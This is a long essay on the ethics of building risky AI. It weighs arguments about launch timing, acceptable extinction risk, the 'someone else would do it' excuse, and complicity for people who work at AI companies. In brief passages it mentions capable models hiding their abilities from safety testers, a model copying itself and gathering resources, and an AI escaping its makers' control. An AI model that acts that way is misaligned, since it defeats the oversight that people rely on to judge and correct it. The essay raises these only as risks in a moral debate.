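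These limits, too, apply to a choice between now and never. When Bostrom allows for delay, he usually finds that a short one is best. He expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the dangerous system and can test it before releasing it widely. He therefore advises moving quickly until then and being ready to pause for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for instance by moving the work to less careful countries.

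His basic timing model makes a short delay look about three times as harmful as it would be. To get an average of 40 remaining years of life, he assumes everyone has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. Only about 0.75% of people actually die in a year, because most are young or middle-aged and will die much later. For a 10% risk that falls by a fifth every year, his formula gives an ideal delay of about five weeks with the 2.5% death rate, but more than five years with the true rate.

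Even a small chance of a very long life also greatly affects the calculation. Suppose a safe superintelligence had only a 1% chance of giving people 1,400 years, and otherwise left their lifespans alone. Average remaining life expectancy would rise to about 54 years, and the acceptable risk of extinction would be 25%. Few people would accept a 25% chance of dying for a 1% chance of living for centuries. Bostrom recognizes that most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and he tries giving less weight to later years. But his discount is mild and lengthens the recommended delays only somewhat.

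In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, the Swedish mathematician Häggström complains that Bostrom leaves out future generations, ignores what people actually want and never mentions consent. Bostrom is open about the first omission. He says in the subtitle of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he is considering existing people, and he warns in the forum version that any overall judgment would have to include other important factors. Häggström doesn't think a disclaimer is enough, because Bostrom put off the half of the analysis most likely to favor caution, and policymakers may act on the half he published.

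Bostrom is most persuasive when he argues that delay also harms people, often the worst off. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a risky early launch and less time to wait. But this means that people's interests conflict, and a calculation of average life expectancy doesn't explain why the people who would lose from an early launch have to accept it.

### Why people may drive but not operate on strangers

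Bostrom's patient decides for himself whether to have the operation. A surgeon who seized a stranger and operated on his heart would wrong him, even if the surgeon correctly judged that the operation improved his chances of survival. People have some sort of right not to have others gamble with their lives, even when the odds are favorable.

The right not to be exposed to risk can't be absolute, because then nobody could drive a car, cook with gas or leave the house with a cold. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Hansson (2003) holds that everyone has this right, but that other considerations can override it when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

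Driving roughly fits this description. Drivers endanger one another, so each accepts the same kind of risk he imposes. People who don't drive still benefit from ambulances and deliveries. Most people accept speed limits, licenses and compulsory insurance, and can vote to change them. After a crash, a victim or her family can claim compensation.

AI development fits this reasoning much less well. A nurse in Peru doesn't expose the staff of OpenAI or Google DeepMind to any danger comparable to the one they may be imposing on her. The staff and their children run the same risk she does, which shows that they aren't simply sacrificing others for their own benefit. But sharing a risk doesn't justify imposing it, just as a drunk driver isn't excused by the danger to himself. The nurse also had no vote on whether to take the risk, and nobody could compensate her after an extinction.

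The developers' best argument is that she would benefit. If AI cured cancer and malaria and everyone received the treatments, she might gain more than they would. But for now she can rely only on the developers' hopes, while many of them own shares in their companies. Hansson's test would be easier to pass if she had an enforceable claim to the benefits and someone other than the companies decided how much danger was acceptable.

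The test is less helpful for deciding how much danger is permissible. A system can share its benefits fairly and still be far too dangerous. To find out whether a 10% risk works to the nurse's advantage, one has to do calculations like those of Jones and Bostrom for her in particular.

Asking for everyone's consent would avoid the calculations, but Häggström explains why the medical model of informed consent doesn't transfer. If every person has a veto, no large project can go ahead. Without one, some people will face a risk they refused, and Hansson has argued that this shouldn't be called informed consent. Häggström asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he suggests the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

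A majority can't simply agree to risk a minority's lives, and small children can't consent at all. But governments regularly rely on votes to justify exposing citizens to smaller risks, and if there were a vote, AI companies would at least have to explain themselves to the people they endanger. No procedure exists for a worldwide vote. The companies could still support attempts to create some form of international approval, and researchers can notice whether their employer does.

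### What each person could reasonably reject

Contractualism requires justifying a risk to each person separately. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposes that an act is wrong if every set of principles allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. To find out, one compares the strongest complaint any single person would have against allowing the act with the strongest any single person would have against forbidding it. One doesn't add up different people's complaints, so a million people's headaches can never outweigh one person's death.

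Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. Suppose a vaccine will spare a million children a paralyzed leg but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing each of them. Ex ante contractualists judge the vaccine by each child's prospects beforehand. Every child has good reason to want it, so nobody can reasonably reject it. Johann Frick defends this view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), using cases of mass vaccination. Ex post contractualists judge the vaccine by how the children's lives will turn out. Some child will probably die, and her complaint is greater than that of any child left with a paralyzed leg, so they conclude that giving the vaccine is wrong. This view gives weight to the victim's complaint, but it would also rule out air travel and most construction work.

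The dispute largely disappears when the risk is extinction. With the vaccine, each child's risk is tiny, yet there is a 63% chance that at least one child will die. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, each person has a 10% chance of dying, and the chance that at least one person will die is also 10%. So nobody can use the usual ex ante defense of dangerous but useful activities, that the risk to each individual is negligible.

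The comparison of complaints can still favor the gamble. Suppose that launching a superintelligence now has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and waiting ten years would reduce this to 2%. A healthy ten-year-old girl in a rich country is very unlikely to die during the wait, so launching now lowers her chance of survival by about eight percentage points. A man with incurable cancer would die well before the ten years are up. If a safe superintelligence would definitely cure him, launching now gives him a 90% chance of survival instead of none. His complaint against waiting seems far stronger than her complaint against launching.

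The girl has two good replies. The first is that the cure is doubtful. If there is only a 5% chance that it would arrive in time, waiting lowers the man's chance of survival by 4.5 percentage points, which is less than launching now would lower hers. The second is that many contractualists think it worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. If the launch goes wrong, the developers will have killed the girl, whereas if they wait and the man dies, cancer will have killed him. She can reasonably reject the launch if both replies hold, but probably can't if neither does, so a contractualist also needs a view about the promised medical benefits.

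Contractualism can explain why it's wrong to gamble with someone's life, but it has trouble explaining what is especially bad about extinction. Because it doesn't add up different people's complaints, the objection to risking eight billion lives is no stronger than the objection to imposing the same risk on one person. And under contractualism, people who will never be born have no complaints.

### How small would the risk have to be?

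Some people try to avoid these theories by naming a level of risk that anyone could accept. Häggström starts with a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a drawbridge that has begun to open, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. He then considers Sam Altman's decision, in August 2025, whether to release GPT-5. A useful product is worth far more than five minutes, but Altman would be risking the lives of everyone on Earth without asking them, and nobody knows the odds.

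Häggström agrees that some risks are too small to matter. A 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of catastrophe wouldn't trouble him, since crossing the street probably has a greater chance of causing a global disaster. He hesitates at one in a million, because with eight billion people the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he won't call this risk forbidden based on that calculation alone, because multiplying very small probabilities by very large harms leads to conclusions that hardly anyone can accept in other cases.

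In 2023, while working at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return for the benefits of AI. He put his own at 2%. He thinks AI might also save humanity from other dangers. Häggström says only that his own figure is far below the present risk, which he puts well into double digits.

He warns companies against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release had a 2% chance of ending the world, humanity would be more likely dead than alive after 35 of them. The forum post *On extinction risk over time and AI* goes further, making the common argument that anyone who accepts an extinction risk once will accept it again, so people must refuse now or die out eventually. A commenter objected that a successful AI might make the world safe enough that nobody has to take such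 a risk again. That is possible, but developers would need evidence that the next system will end the danger, and so far they have followed each release with work on a more powerful one.

Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers and doesn't think their safety tests can meet it. Testers can't try every situation a model will face, a capable model may hide what it can do, and testers have to run the model before they know whether running it is safe. These are strong objections to treating a passed test as proof of safety, but weaker objections to using tests as one source of evidence, since a test that reveals a serious danger is useful even if passing it means little.

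The smallest well-known limit on such a risk comes from the Manhattan Project. Before the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, some of the project's physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had told her he would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. She wrote that the calculations put it slightly lower, so the work continued.

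There are good reasons to doubt this story. It rests on Buck's account of a conversation many years after the events. The physicist Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, later denied that there had ever been a real chance of igniting the atmosphere. The technical report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, dated 1946, argues that ignition was very unlikely but ends by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". Häggström notes that OpenAI used similar words in 2023 about whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources, and released the model anyway.

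If Compton did name that figure, it suggests how cautious people thought a responsible scientist should be, though that doesn't make it the right limit. A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% is accepting a risk more than 30,000 times Compton's supposed limit and five times Aaronson's. The bomb's designers could also check their fears against known physics, and AI developers have nothing comparable.

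### Are utilitarians too ready to gamble?

*Suicidal Compassion*, a guest essay in AI Frontiers (September 9, 2026), blames the moral views of people inside the AI companies. It claims that many of them are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of well-being across all beings that can feel. If AIs could be happier than people and far more numerous, a total utilitarian might prefer a universe full of them and accept human extinction to bring it about. The essay describes a hypothetical case in which employees release AIs with utilitarian values after the public has voted to keep humans in charge.

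The evidence that anyone at a company would do this is thin. The essay relies on an estimate by AI researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. It also cites two marriages, one now over, and a house shared in 2016 as links between senior people at Anthropic and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has many utilitarian members. Critch's figure is one person's impression, and living with an effective altruist doesn't mean someone supports replacing humanity. The essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

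Utilitarians can also reply that their theory usually supports caution. If future people count, extinction is the worst thing that could happen, and almost any delay that makes it less likely is worthwhile. Bostrom's argument for speed depends on leaving future people out. On their theory, replacing humanity would be right only if AIs can feel, the ones that take over would be happy, and their happiness would make up for the loss of ours. An AI that escaped its makers' control might well be unable to feel, or be unhappy. A utilitarian who felt sure that all three conditions were met would be dangerous in a senior job, but so would an employee who risked extinction for national glory or a larger bonus.

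A better version of the charge concerns consent. A utilitarian sees other people's agreement as useful, perhaps very useful, but will go ahead without it if she expects good enough results. Her decision then depends heavily on her own calculations. The highest acceptable risk is about 2% in one of Jones's calculations, 29% in another and 97% in Bostrom's simplest one, and the differences come from assumptions that nobody can yet check. If an employee wrongly settles on 97%, she will have risked the lives of everyone who would have chosen 2%, so even a utilitarian has a reason to ask them first.

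## Does one researcher's work matter if someone else would do it?

A researcher may agree that nobody should be building dangerous AI and still take a job building it, because "if I don't, someone else will." She thinks the same systems will be built, and will be just as dangerous, whether or not she works on them. She can believe this without believing that the work is safe or that its benefits justify the risk. If she's right, she would give up her career by resigning without making anyone safer.

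People often confuse the excuse that someone else would do the work with the excuse that one person among thousands contributes too little to matter. An inventor working alone, with a rival a week behind him, can use the first excuse but not the second, because his contribution isn't small. If nobody would replace a clerk, she can't say that someone else would do her work, but she can still call her contribution small. An argument that refutes one excuse may therefore not refute the other.

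### Stolen beans and harmless torturers

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover distinguishes several arguments that one person's act matters little. He expects most people not to take the argument that someone else will do it very seriously, but he admits that it's very hard to contest if moral decisions depend wholly or mainly on consequences.

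Glover's best-known example is about harms too small to notice. A hundred bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each eats one villager's plate of a hundred baked beans. By the following week they have developed scruples, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate instead, because nobody can notice the loss of a single bean. The villagers go just as hungry, but the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (Glover, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013).

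Glover concludes that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the total harm. He calls this the Principle of Divisibility. Pomona College's course notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), explain it with the same example. The bandits took 10,000 beans from the villagers in the second raid, so each bandit's share of the harm is 100 beans, or one lunch, the same as in the first raid.

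Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a crueler version. A thousand torturers each turn up the dial of an electric-shock machine by one notch. The victim can't tell any setting from the next, but he is in agony by the last one. Parfit also describes 10,000 people who could each pour a pint of water into a cart for 10,000 men suffering from thirst in the desert. No man would notice the extra drop he got from a single pint, but together the pints would relieve them all.

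Parfit proposes that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. The philosopher Julia Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, objects that each torturer can deny that his act belongs to the set, since turning the dial up one notch made no difference. Parfit also suggests that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, in which case each torturer does a little harm. Many people find that hard to believe, since pain is bad because of how it feels.

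AI researchers don't need to settle this dispute about pain, because extinction would be just as bad for people who had never noticed the risk of it rising. A researcher adds a small chance of an enormous harm, which is easier to reason about than the effect of one bean or one notch on a dial.

### Kagan's chickens

Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold about 25. Most customers have no effect on how many chickens suffer on factory farms. But a customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more. On average, her purchase therefore harms one chicken, the same as if the butcher had ordered a single bird for her. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because a larger crate makes triggering an order less likely and more harmful in the same proportion.

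Kagan then corrects a simplification. A purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. If 67 people buy chickens that day, the butcher orders two crates, and he would still have ordered two if any one of them had stayed home. Even the fiftieth customer made no difference, because the next one would have triggered the order instead. Customers don't know the total in advance, so each still has a 1 in 25 chance of making a difference.

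He thinks the torturers are in the same position. The victim says he isn't in pain when the dial is at zero and says he is when it reaches a thousand, so his answer must change somewhere in between. At least one notch must therefore affect how he feels, and each torturer risks having turned it.

An AI project can work like this too. Suppose 5,000 people together bring a dangerous system into existence a year sooner, and each accounts for an equal part of that year, about an hour and three quarters. Almost certainly, nothing important would have happened in that time. But there is a small chance that somebody would have found a fatal flaw in the system, or that two governments would have agreed to stop it. If a year's delay would cut the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point, then on average an hour and three quarters would cut it by two in a million.

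Kagan accepts that his argument fails when a person knows her act won't make a difference. If a customer somehow learned that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day, her own purchase would have no expected harm, and a consequentialist couldn't object to it (unless it encouraged other people to buy chickens). *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, similarly accepts that if everyone else is certain to cause the harm whatever you do, holding back is pointless and they are the ones at fault.

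So Kagan answers the excuse that one contribution is too small, but he doesn't answer the excuse that someone else will do the work. A researcher who knew that an equally good substitute would start the same morning would be in the same position as the customer who knew about the other 66.

### Nefsky's objection

Nefsky denies that every collective harm has a trigger, a single act that makes the difference. Kagan describes a village whose fish stock will crash if several dozen people each take one fish too many, and he assumes that at some point one fish makes the difference. Nefsky suggests in her 2011 reply (quoted in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, 2013) that there may be no sharp line between a stock that can replenish itself and one that can't. In that case, no single fish would make the difference.

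She also imagines someone slowly raising the voltage on a machine that registers only whole kilovolts. As the voltage nears one kilovolt, the reading could change at any moment. She thinks the change is probably caused by a fluctuation in the machine or its surroundings, so we can't say the reading would have stayed at zero without the last tiny increase.

*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* defends Kagan on both points. It may be vague which fish stocks count as healthy, but the number of young fish that hatch is precise, so each fish taken either does a little damage or has a chance of doing a lot. Whatever fluctuation occurs in the machine, its reading would change at some lowest voltage, so one of the earlier increases made the difference even if the last one didn't.

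This defense works well for extinction, since humanity either survives or it doesn't. It works slightly less well for a permanent loss of control, because people might lose their influence over AI gradually. But each step would then leave them with slightly less influence, which is still a small harm. The countless accidents that affect a launch date, such as a late delivery of chips or an engineer's flu, don't justify the excuse either. They make it impossible to know whose work was decisive, so everyone involved has to think in probabilities.

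Nefsky also has a more practical objection. In *The Problem of Collective Impact* (2016), a summary of her work, she argues that even where an act has some chance of making a difference, the chance can be so tiny that for all practical purposes the act won't make one. She relies partly on the philosopher Mark Budolfson. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018), he disputes the claim by Kagan and others that expected consequences solve the problem. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) describes one of his reasons, which is that supply chains contain buffers. For example, if a shop throws away unsold chickens every night, one fewer customer may only mean that it throws away one more chicken. A shopper who knows about these buffers can be more confident than Kagan's averages suggest that her purchase won't affect the farm.

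AI companies have buffers as well. A team that finishes its code three weeks before the chips arrive hasn't sped up the next model by finishing early, and a researcher on that team can reasonably say that her last few late nights changed nothing. It's harder to believe this about her whole job, because a company with that much slack would be paying her for nothing, and she would have to explain why it hired her.

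Budolfson makes another argument about climate change, which Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, sets out. Even if one car trip pushes emissions past a dangerous threshold, another driver would have pushed them past it a fraction of a second later, and the storms and floods would have been just as likely. The comparison with AI breaks down if time is what people need in order to make AI safe. Each hour of delay then has some chance of being the hour in which they succeed. (If delay doesn't make AI safer, the researcher has a better defense than replaceability.)

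Nefsky's own solution is that a person can help to bring something about without making a difference to whether it happens. Many voters see their vote as a small step toward electing their candidate, even though they don't expect the result to depend on it. On this view, a researcher who leaves a dangerous project may be helping to slow it even if it never visibly slows. She would then have a moral reason to leave, but she still wouldn't know how strong it is compared with her reasons to stay.

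### MacAskill on taking the job anyway

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2013) uses the idea that someone else would do the work to give career advice. He imagines Sophie, a graduate who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity. If she declines, the charity will hire somebody slightly less good who saves nine, so by taking the job she saves only one additional life a week. If she instead takes a lucrative job and gives most of her salary away, nearly all the good her donations do is additional, because hardly anyone who might have had the job in her place would have done the same.

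MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harmful work. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company and donates much of her pay. Someone else would have done the job and produced the same emissions, so she makes nobody worse off, and she may find ways to emit less. He concludes that a morally controversial career can often be a better choice than a harmless one that pays less. He doesn't think replaceability justifies becoming a hit man or a concentration camp guard, even though someone else might take those jobs too.

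MacAskill's most striking example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. MacAskill also discusses George, a character invented by the philosopher Bernard Williams. George opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job making them that will otherwise go to someone much keener. If only results matter, George should take the job and work slowly.

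Few capabilities researchers resemble Schindler or George, because most work as hard as they can. A hardworking researcher who is good at making models more powerful probably does more of the dangerous work than her replacement would have done. She could still defend herself by pointing to her donations, but by MacAskill's reasoning, she would then have to show that they prevent more harm than her extra talent causes. A researcher who instead worked badly on purpose would have to deceive her colleagues every day, probably for a small effect.

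MacAskill admits in a footnote that replacement can be "considerably more complex" than in his example of Sophie. He leaves the complications aside because they don't affect his philosophical point, but they matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to accept a job.

### What happens when someone turns a job down

80,000 Hours, a careers charity that MacAskill helped found, used the replaceability argument in its early days, partly to defend taking jobs that might be harmful. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), the charity apologized for sometimes making the argument sound too simple. It still held that a person's real effect is smaller than it first looks, but now stressed that nobody knows how much smaller. A very harmful job would still do a lot of harm even if replaceability halved the person's effect.

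It gave three reasons for doubt. The employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. The offer usually goes to the top candidate, and the next one may be noticeably worse. The candidate who loses out works somewhere else, so taking a job also changes what that person does.

80,000 Hours later applied these points to AI. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024) says the replaceability argument is not "that strong", even though so many people apply to these companies. It takes the companies' high salaries and fast hiring as signs that they are short of talent. It adds that it is common sense not to do harmful work yourself even if it would get done anyway, and that many philosophers agree a person can share responsibility for a harm that would have happened without them.

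High salaries are only indirect evidence that researchers are hard to replace. A company may pay its top few hundred researchers very well and still have dozens of excellent applicants for each ordinary engineering post. It may also spend an unfilled post's salary on computing power, which would make up for some of the missing person's contribution. A researcher can learn more by asking people who hire for her team how long the last vacancy stayed open and how the second choice compared with the first. If the vacancy was filled in two weeks and the top two candidates were about equally good, she is probably very replaceable.

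But even then somebody has to leave another job to take hers. Todd (2012), another of the charity's founders, argues in the thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that a replacement usually needs replacing too, and so on down a chain. Suppose a researcher does 100 units of capabilities work at one company. Her replacement does 90, but he leaves a rival company where he was doing 80, and the rival replaces him with a former banker who does 70. Her departure removes 10 units of work from the first company but 20 across both companies, or 90 across both if the rival can't replace him. The industry loses little only if plenty of capable people are waiting to join it.

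### An illustrative estimate of one person's share

Suppose, for illustration, that a company's work adds 1 percentage point to the risk of extinction, after accounting for what its rivals would do if it didn't exist, and that its 5,000 staff contribute equally. Each then adds 0.01 / 5,000, or two in a million, to the risk, which amounts to 16,000 expected deaths among 8 billion people. If a replacement would add 90% as much risk, a researcher who takes the job adds only the other tenth, or 1,600 expected deaths.

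Kagan's criticism of the idea of shares shows why dividing by the number of staff is risky. If five people rescue 25 others when four would have been enough, an equal share credits each rescuer with five lives, although any one of them could have saved someone else instead. The estimate of 16,000 is therefore correct only if each departure would lower the risk by the same amount. Suppose extra staff get in one another's way, so that the company's effect grows with the square root of its size. The next person to leave would then lower the risk by only half as much, and the estimate would fall to 8,000, or 800 if the company hires a replacement.

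The staff of a real company don't contribute equally, either. If 500 researchers account for four fifths of the added risk, each adds 128,000 expected deaths, and each of the other 4,500 employees adds about 3,600. This inequality changes a person's share more than most plausible corrections for crowding do. The researchers may also be the hardest to replace.

In the table, contributions are equal again, while the share of the work a replacement would do and the company's effect on the risk both vary.

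| Company's effect on the risk of extinction | No replacement | Replacement does 50% as much | Replacement does 90% as much | Replacement does 99% as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 1 point | 16,000 more deaths | 8,000 more | 1,600 more | 160 more |
| Raises it by 0.1 points | 1,600 more deaths | 800 more | 160 more | 16 more |
| Lowers it by 0.1 points | 1,600 fewer deaths | 800 fewer | 160 fewer | 16 fewer |
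| Lowers it by 1 point | 16,000 fewer deaths | 8,000 fewer | 1,600 fewer | 160 fewer |

Being easier to replace makes every number in the table smaller, but it never turns a harmful job into a helpful one. Even the researcher whose replacement would do 99% as much adds 160 expected deaths if the company raises the risk by 1 point, and hardly anyone would knowingly accept that for a better salary. If the company lowers the risk by 1 point, the same work prevents 160 expected deaths. So she should ask whether the company makes a catastrophe more or less likely before she asks who would replace her. Some people think that a careful company lowers the risk by staying ahead of reckless ones, and if they're right about her employer, the bottom half of the table applies to her.

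There are exceptions. If her replacement would do more harm than she does, as George's would, her presence reduces the harm even at a harmful company. A researcher who believes this about herself should have some evidence for it, such as a dangerous project that she talked her team out of. A chain of replacements can also reverse the result. Suppose her departure from the harmful company prevents 1,600 expected deaths, but her replacement leaves a safety job in which he was lowering the risk by one in a million, and nobody takes that job over. The loss of his safety work adds 8,000 expected deaths, so her departure does more harm than good. It still matters most whether each job makes the world safer or more dangerous, but she now has to consider his old job as well as hers.

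A researcher is unlikely to be sure whether her company raises or lowers the risk. If she thinks there's a 60% chance that it adds 1 point and a 40% chance that it removes 1 point, the company adds 0.2 points on average, and her work adds 3,200 expected deaths without a replacement or 320 with one who does 90% as much. If she reverses the chances, her work prevents the same number of deaths in each case. At 50% each, the expected effect is zero however hard she is to replace. So a fairly modest change in her opinion of her employer can reverse the answer, while learning that a replacement would do 95% as much, rather than 90%, would only halve the number.

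Nefsky would see a different problem with numbers like these. In her paper on climate change, she compares Ms. Lavish, who drives her SUV everywhere, including for fun on Sundays, with Ms. Green, who uses hardly any energy but occasionally drives to the woods to hike. If one of Ms. Green's trips emits as much carbon dioxide as one of Ms. Lavish's and brings her about as much pleasure, then under a theory based on expected harm, either both trips are wrong or neither is. Nefsky thinks we should be able to criticize Ms. Lavish without forbidding Ms. Green's trip.

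The same thing happens in the AI example. If the 16,000 expected deaths come from 1,000 days of work, each day adds 16. An electrician who spends one day repairing the company's cooling system might add just as many, and it seems excessive to call him a serious wrongdoer. Nefsky suggests that duties of this kind are imperfect, meaning that people must refrain often enough but not every time. That seems sensible for the electrician, who might reasonably take one such job and turn down the next five. It is less helpful to a full-time researcher, because she decides about all 1,000 days at once when she accepts the job.

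Her replaceability matters more once she has decided her company does harm and is choosing where to go instead. Suppose she can join a safety team where she would lower the risk by one in a million, saving 8,000 lives in expectation. If the team would otherwise hire somebody 90% as good, she adds only 800. If the post has been empty for a year because nobody else can do the work, she adds nearly the full 8,000. If two safety jobs look equally useful, she should usually take the one the employer is struggling to fill.

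## When does contributing to a dangerous project make a person complicit?

MacAskill's reasoning implies that George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's thought experiment, should take the weapons job and work slowly. In the University of Notre Dame's teaching version, *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, George has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research into chemical warfare. George says he can't accept. The older man isn't keen on chemical weapons either, but he points out that if George refuses, the job will go to a keener rival.

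George wouldn't make anything worse by accepting, and he might make something better. Many people still feel that he would be taking part in something wrong. If they're right, a person can be complicit without making any difference to what happens. Being complicit here means being morally responsible for contributing to a wrong that others carry out or that a group commits together.

Williams doesn't deny that a refusal may have worse results, but he thinks other things count too. He holds that each of us is "specially responsible" for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what other people do (quoted in Hauptli, 2013, *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams' "Against Utilitarianism"*). A consequentialist can't make this distinction. On the consequentialist view, if George refuses and his rival develops a deadlier gas, George is as responsible as if he had developed it himself, because he could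 have prevented it. Williams calls this doctrine negative responsibility.

Williams thinks the doctrine undermines George's integrity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) explains that he means wholeness rather than honesty. People have integrity when their actions come from their own deepest commitments. A utilitarian George has to treat his opposition to chemical weapons as one preference among billions and drop it whenever working at the laboratory would satisfy more preferences overall, so what he does with his life depends on his rival's ambitions.

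Williams never says that George must refuse, though readers often take the story that way. In a companion example, twenty villagers will die unless a traveler named Jim shoots one of them himself, and Williams supposes that Jim probably should. Integrity explains why adding up the results isn't enough to decide what either man should do, but it doesn't forbid either man any choice.

George can be accused of protecting his integrity at other people's expense, since the people who breathe the deadlier gas gain nothing from it. Williams expects utilitarians to call a refusal self-indulgent. He answers that they treat George's revulsion as an unpleasant feeling to be weighed against other harms, when it is part of how George tells right from wrong. That answers the charge of squeamishness, but it doesn't justify George's refusal to the victims. His only remaining defense is to doubt that anyone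 knows so exactly what the rival would do, which is often reasonable.

Integrity also gives AI researchers less guidance than it seems to, because what it requires depends on a person's commitments. A researcher might betray hers by joining a frontier AI company, but someone who has spent ten years trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, and thinks she can do it only from inside one, would betray hers by leaving.

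### Kutz on joining in

Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, holds people accountable for what their group does even if the group could easily have done it without them. One of his examples is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew made much difference. Levine writes in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that we would think badly of an airman who used the fact that he hadn't affected the number of deaths as a reason not to care about what had happened. The airman is connected to the fire in a way that someone who was at home in Iowa at the time is not.

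*Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) sets out Kutz's principle that people are accountable for a wrong or harm that others cause if they intentionally participate in it, "independently of the actual difference" they make. Kutz's reason is that people who act together share an aim. If you buy the wine for a picnic and a friend buys the cheese, the picnic explains both purchases, and each of you can say "we had a picnic." Likewise, each airman who took part in the Dresden raid can say "we bombed Dresden."

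Employees of a dangerous project often say that they share only some smaller aim, not the project's. Kutz imagines Miriam, who leans toward pacifism but works in a university laboratory on technology that the Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. When Miriam says that she only works in the lab, Kutz answers that she can't sustain this view of herself, because her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. Pauer-Studer objects that some people can sustain such a view, because they are very good at deceiving themselves. She would ask whether Miriam's description of her job fits the aims and rules of the institution that employs her, regardless of what Miriam believes. A pretraining researcher who says she only does math fails this test, because her employer created the job to make the next model more powerful.

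Kutz considers people complicit only if they participate intentionally. Lawson (2013) extends the principle to people who participate knowingly, which would include a contractor who doesn't care about the company's plans but knows what it is building.

Either version applies only if the group is doing something wrong. Nobody at an AI company is trying to cause a catastrophe, but the staff are together building a system that might cause one. Whether they are complicit depends on whether building it imposes an unjustified risk on everyone. If it does, they are complicit even if no catastrophe follows, just as Clifford's shipowner would have been guilty if the ship had arrived safely. Judging whether they are complicit therefore requires deciding how much risk is permissible.

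Kutz's principle also seems to draw too few distinctions for judging people at a large company. An adviser nobody listens to and the person who designs the company's largest models have both joined the project, but hardly anyone would blame them equally.

### A scale of complicity

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, treat complicity as a matter of degree. Chiara Lepora is a doctor who has worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and Robert Goodin is a philosopher. On their account, a person is complicit if she contributes to someone else's wrong and knows, or should know, that she is doing so. She needn't share its purpose. Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula:

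blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness is how serious the main wrong is. Responsibility depends on how freely the person acted and whether she knew she was contributing and knew the project was wrong. Contribution depends on how central her part was, how close it was to the harm, whether she could undo it, and whether she helped with the planning. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery, but he has no choice, so his responsibility and blame are both zero.

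Suppose a pretraining researcher, a safety researcher and a payroll manager at the same company all put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. Suppose also that the company is wrong to impose this risk, and that this wrong has a badness of 1. These numbers and the ones below are invented.

| Person | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researcher | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.26 |
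| Safety researcher | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Payroll manager | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The pretraining researcher scores highest because there would be no model without pretraining and she could earn a good living elsewhere. She may be more than an accomplice. Lepora and Goodin distinguish contributors from co-principals, whose actions are part of the wrong itself, like a getaway driver's in a bank robbery. Reagle counts someone who only improves a facial-recognition algorithm as a contributor to its later misuse. Consultants who install a tracking system for an oppressive regime are co-principals. A researcher who helps decide how large the next model will be, and then trains it, looks more like the consultants.

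If someone else would do a researcher's job, that can lower her score for contribution, but not to zero. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution essential if the wrong couldn't have happened without it in any similar situation, and potentially essential if it would have been needed in some of the ways events might have gone. For example, a backup assassin's contribution is potentially essential even if the first assassin succeeds.

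The safety researcher contributes too, since her work may make the model easier to sell and her presence may reassure regulators. How much she contributes varies widely between safety jobs. The scale measures only her part in the wrong, so the final judgment must account separately for any harm she prevents.

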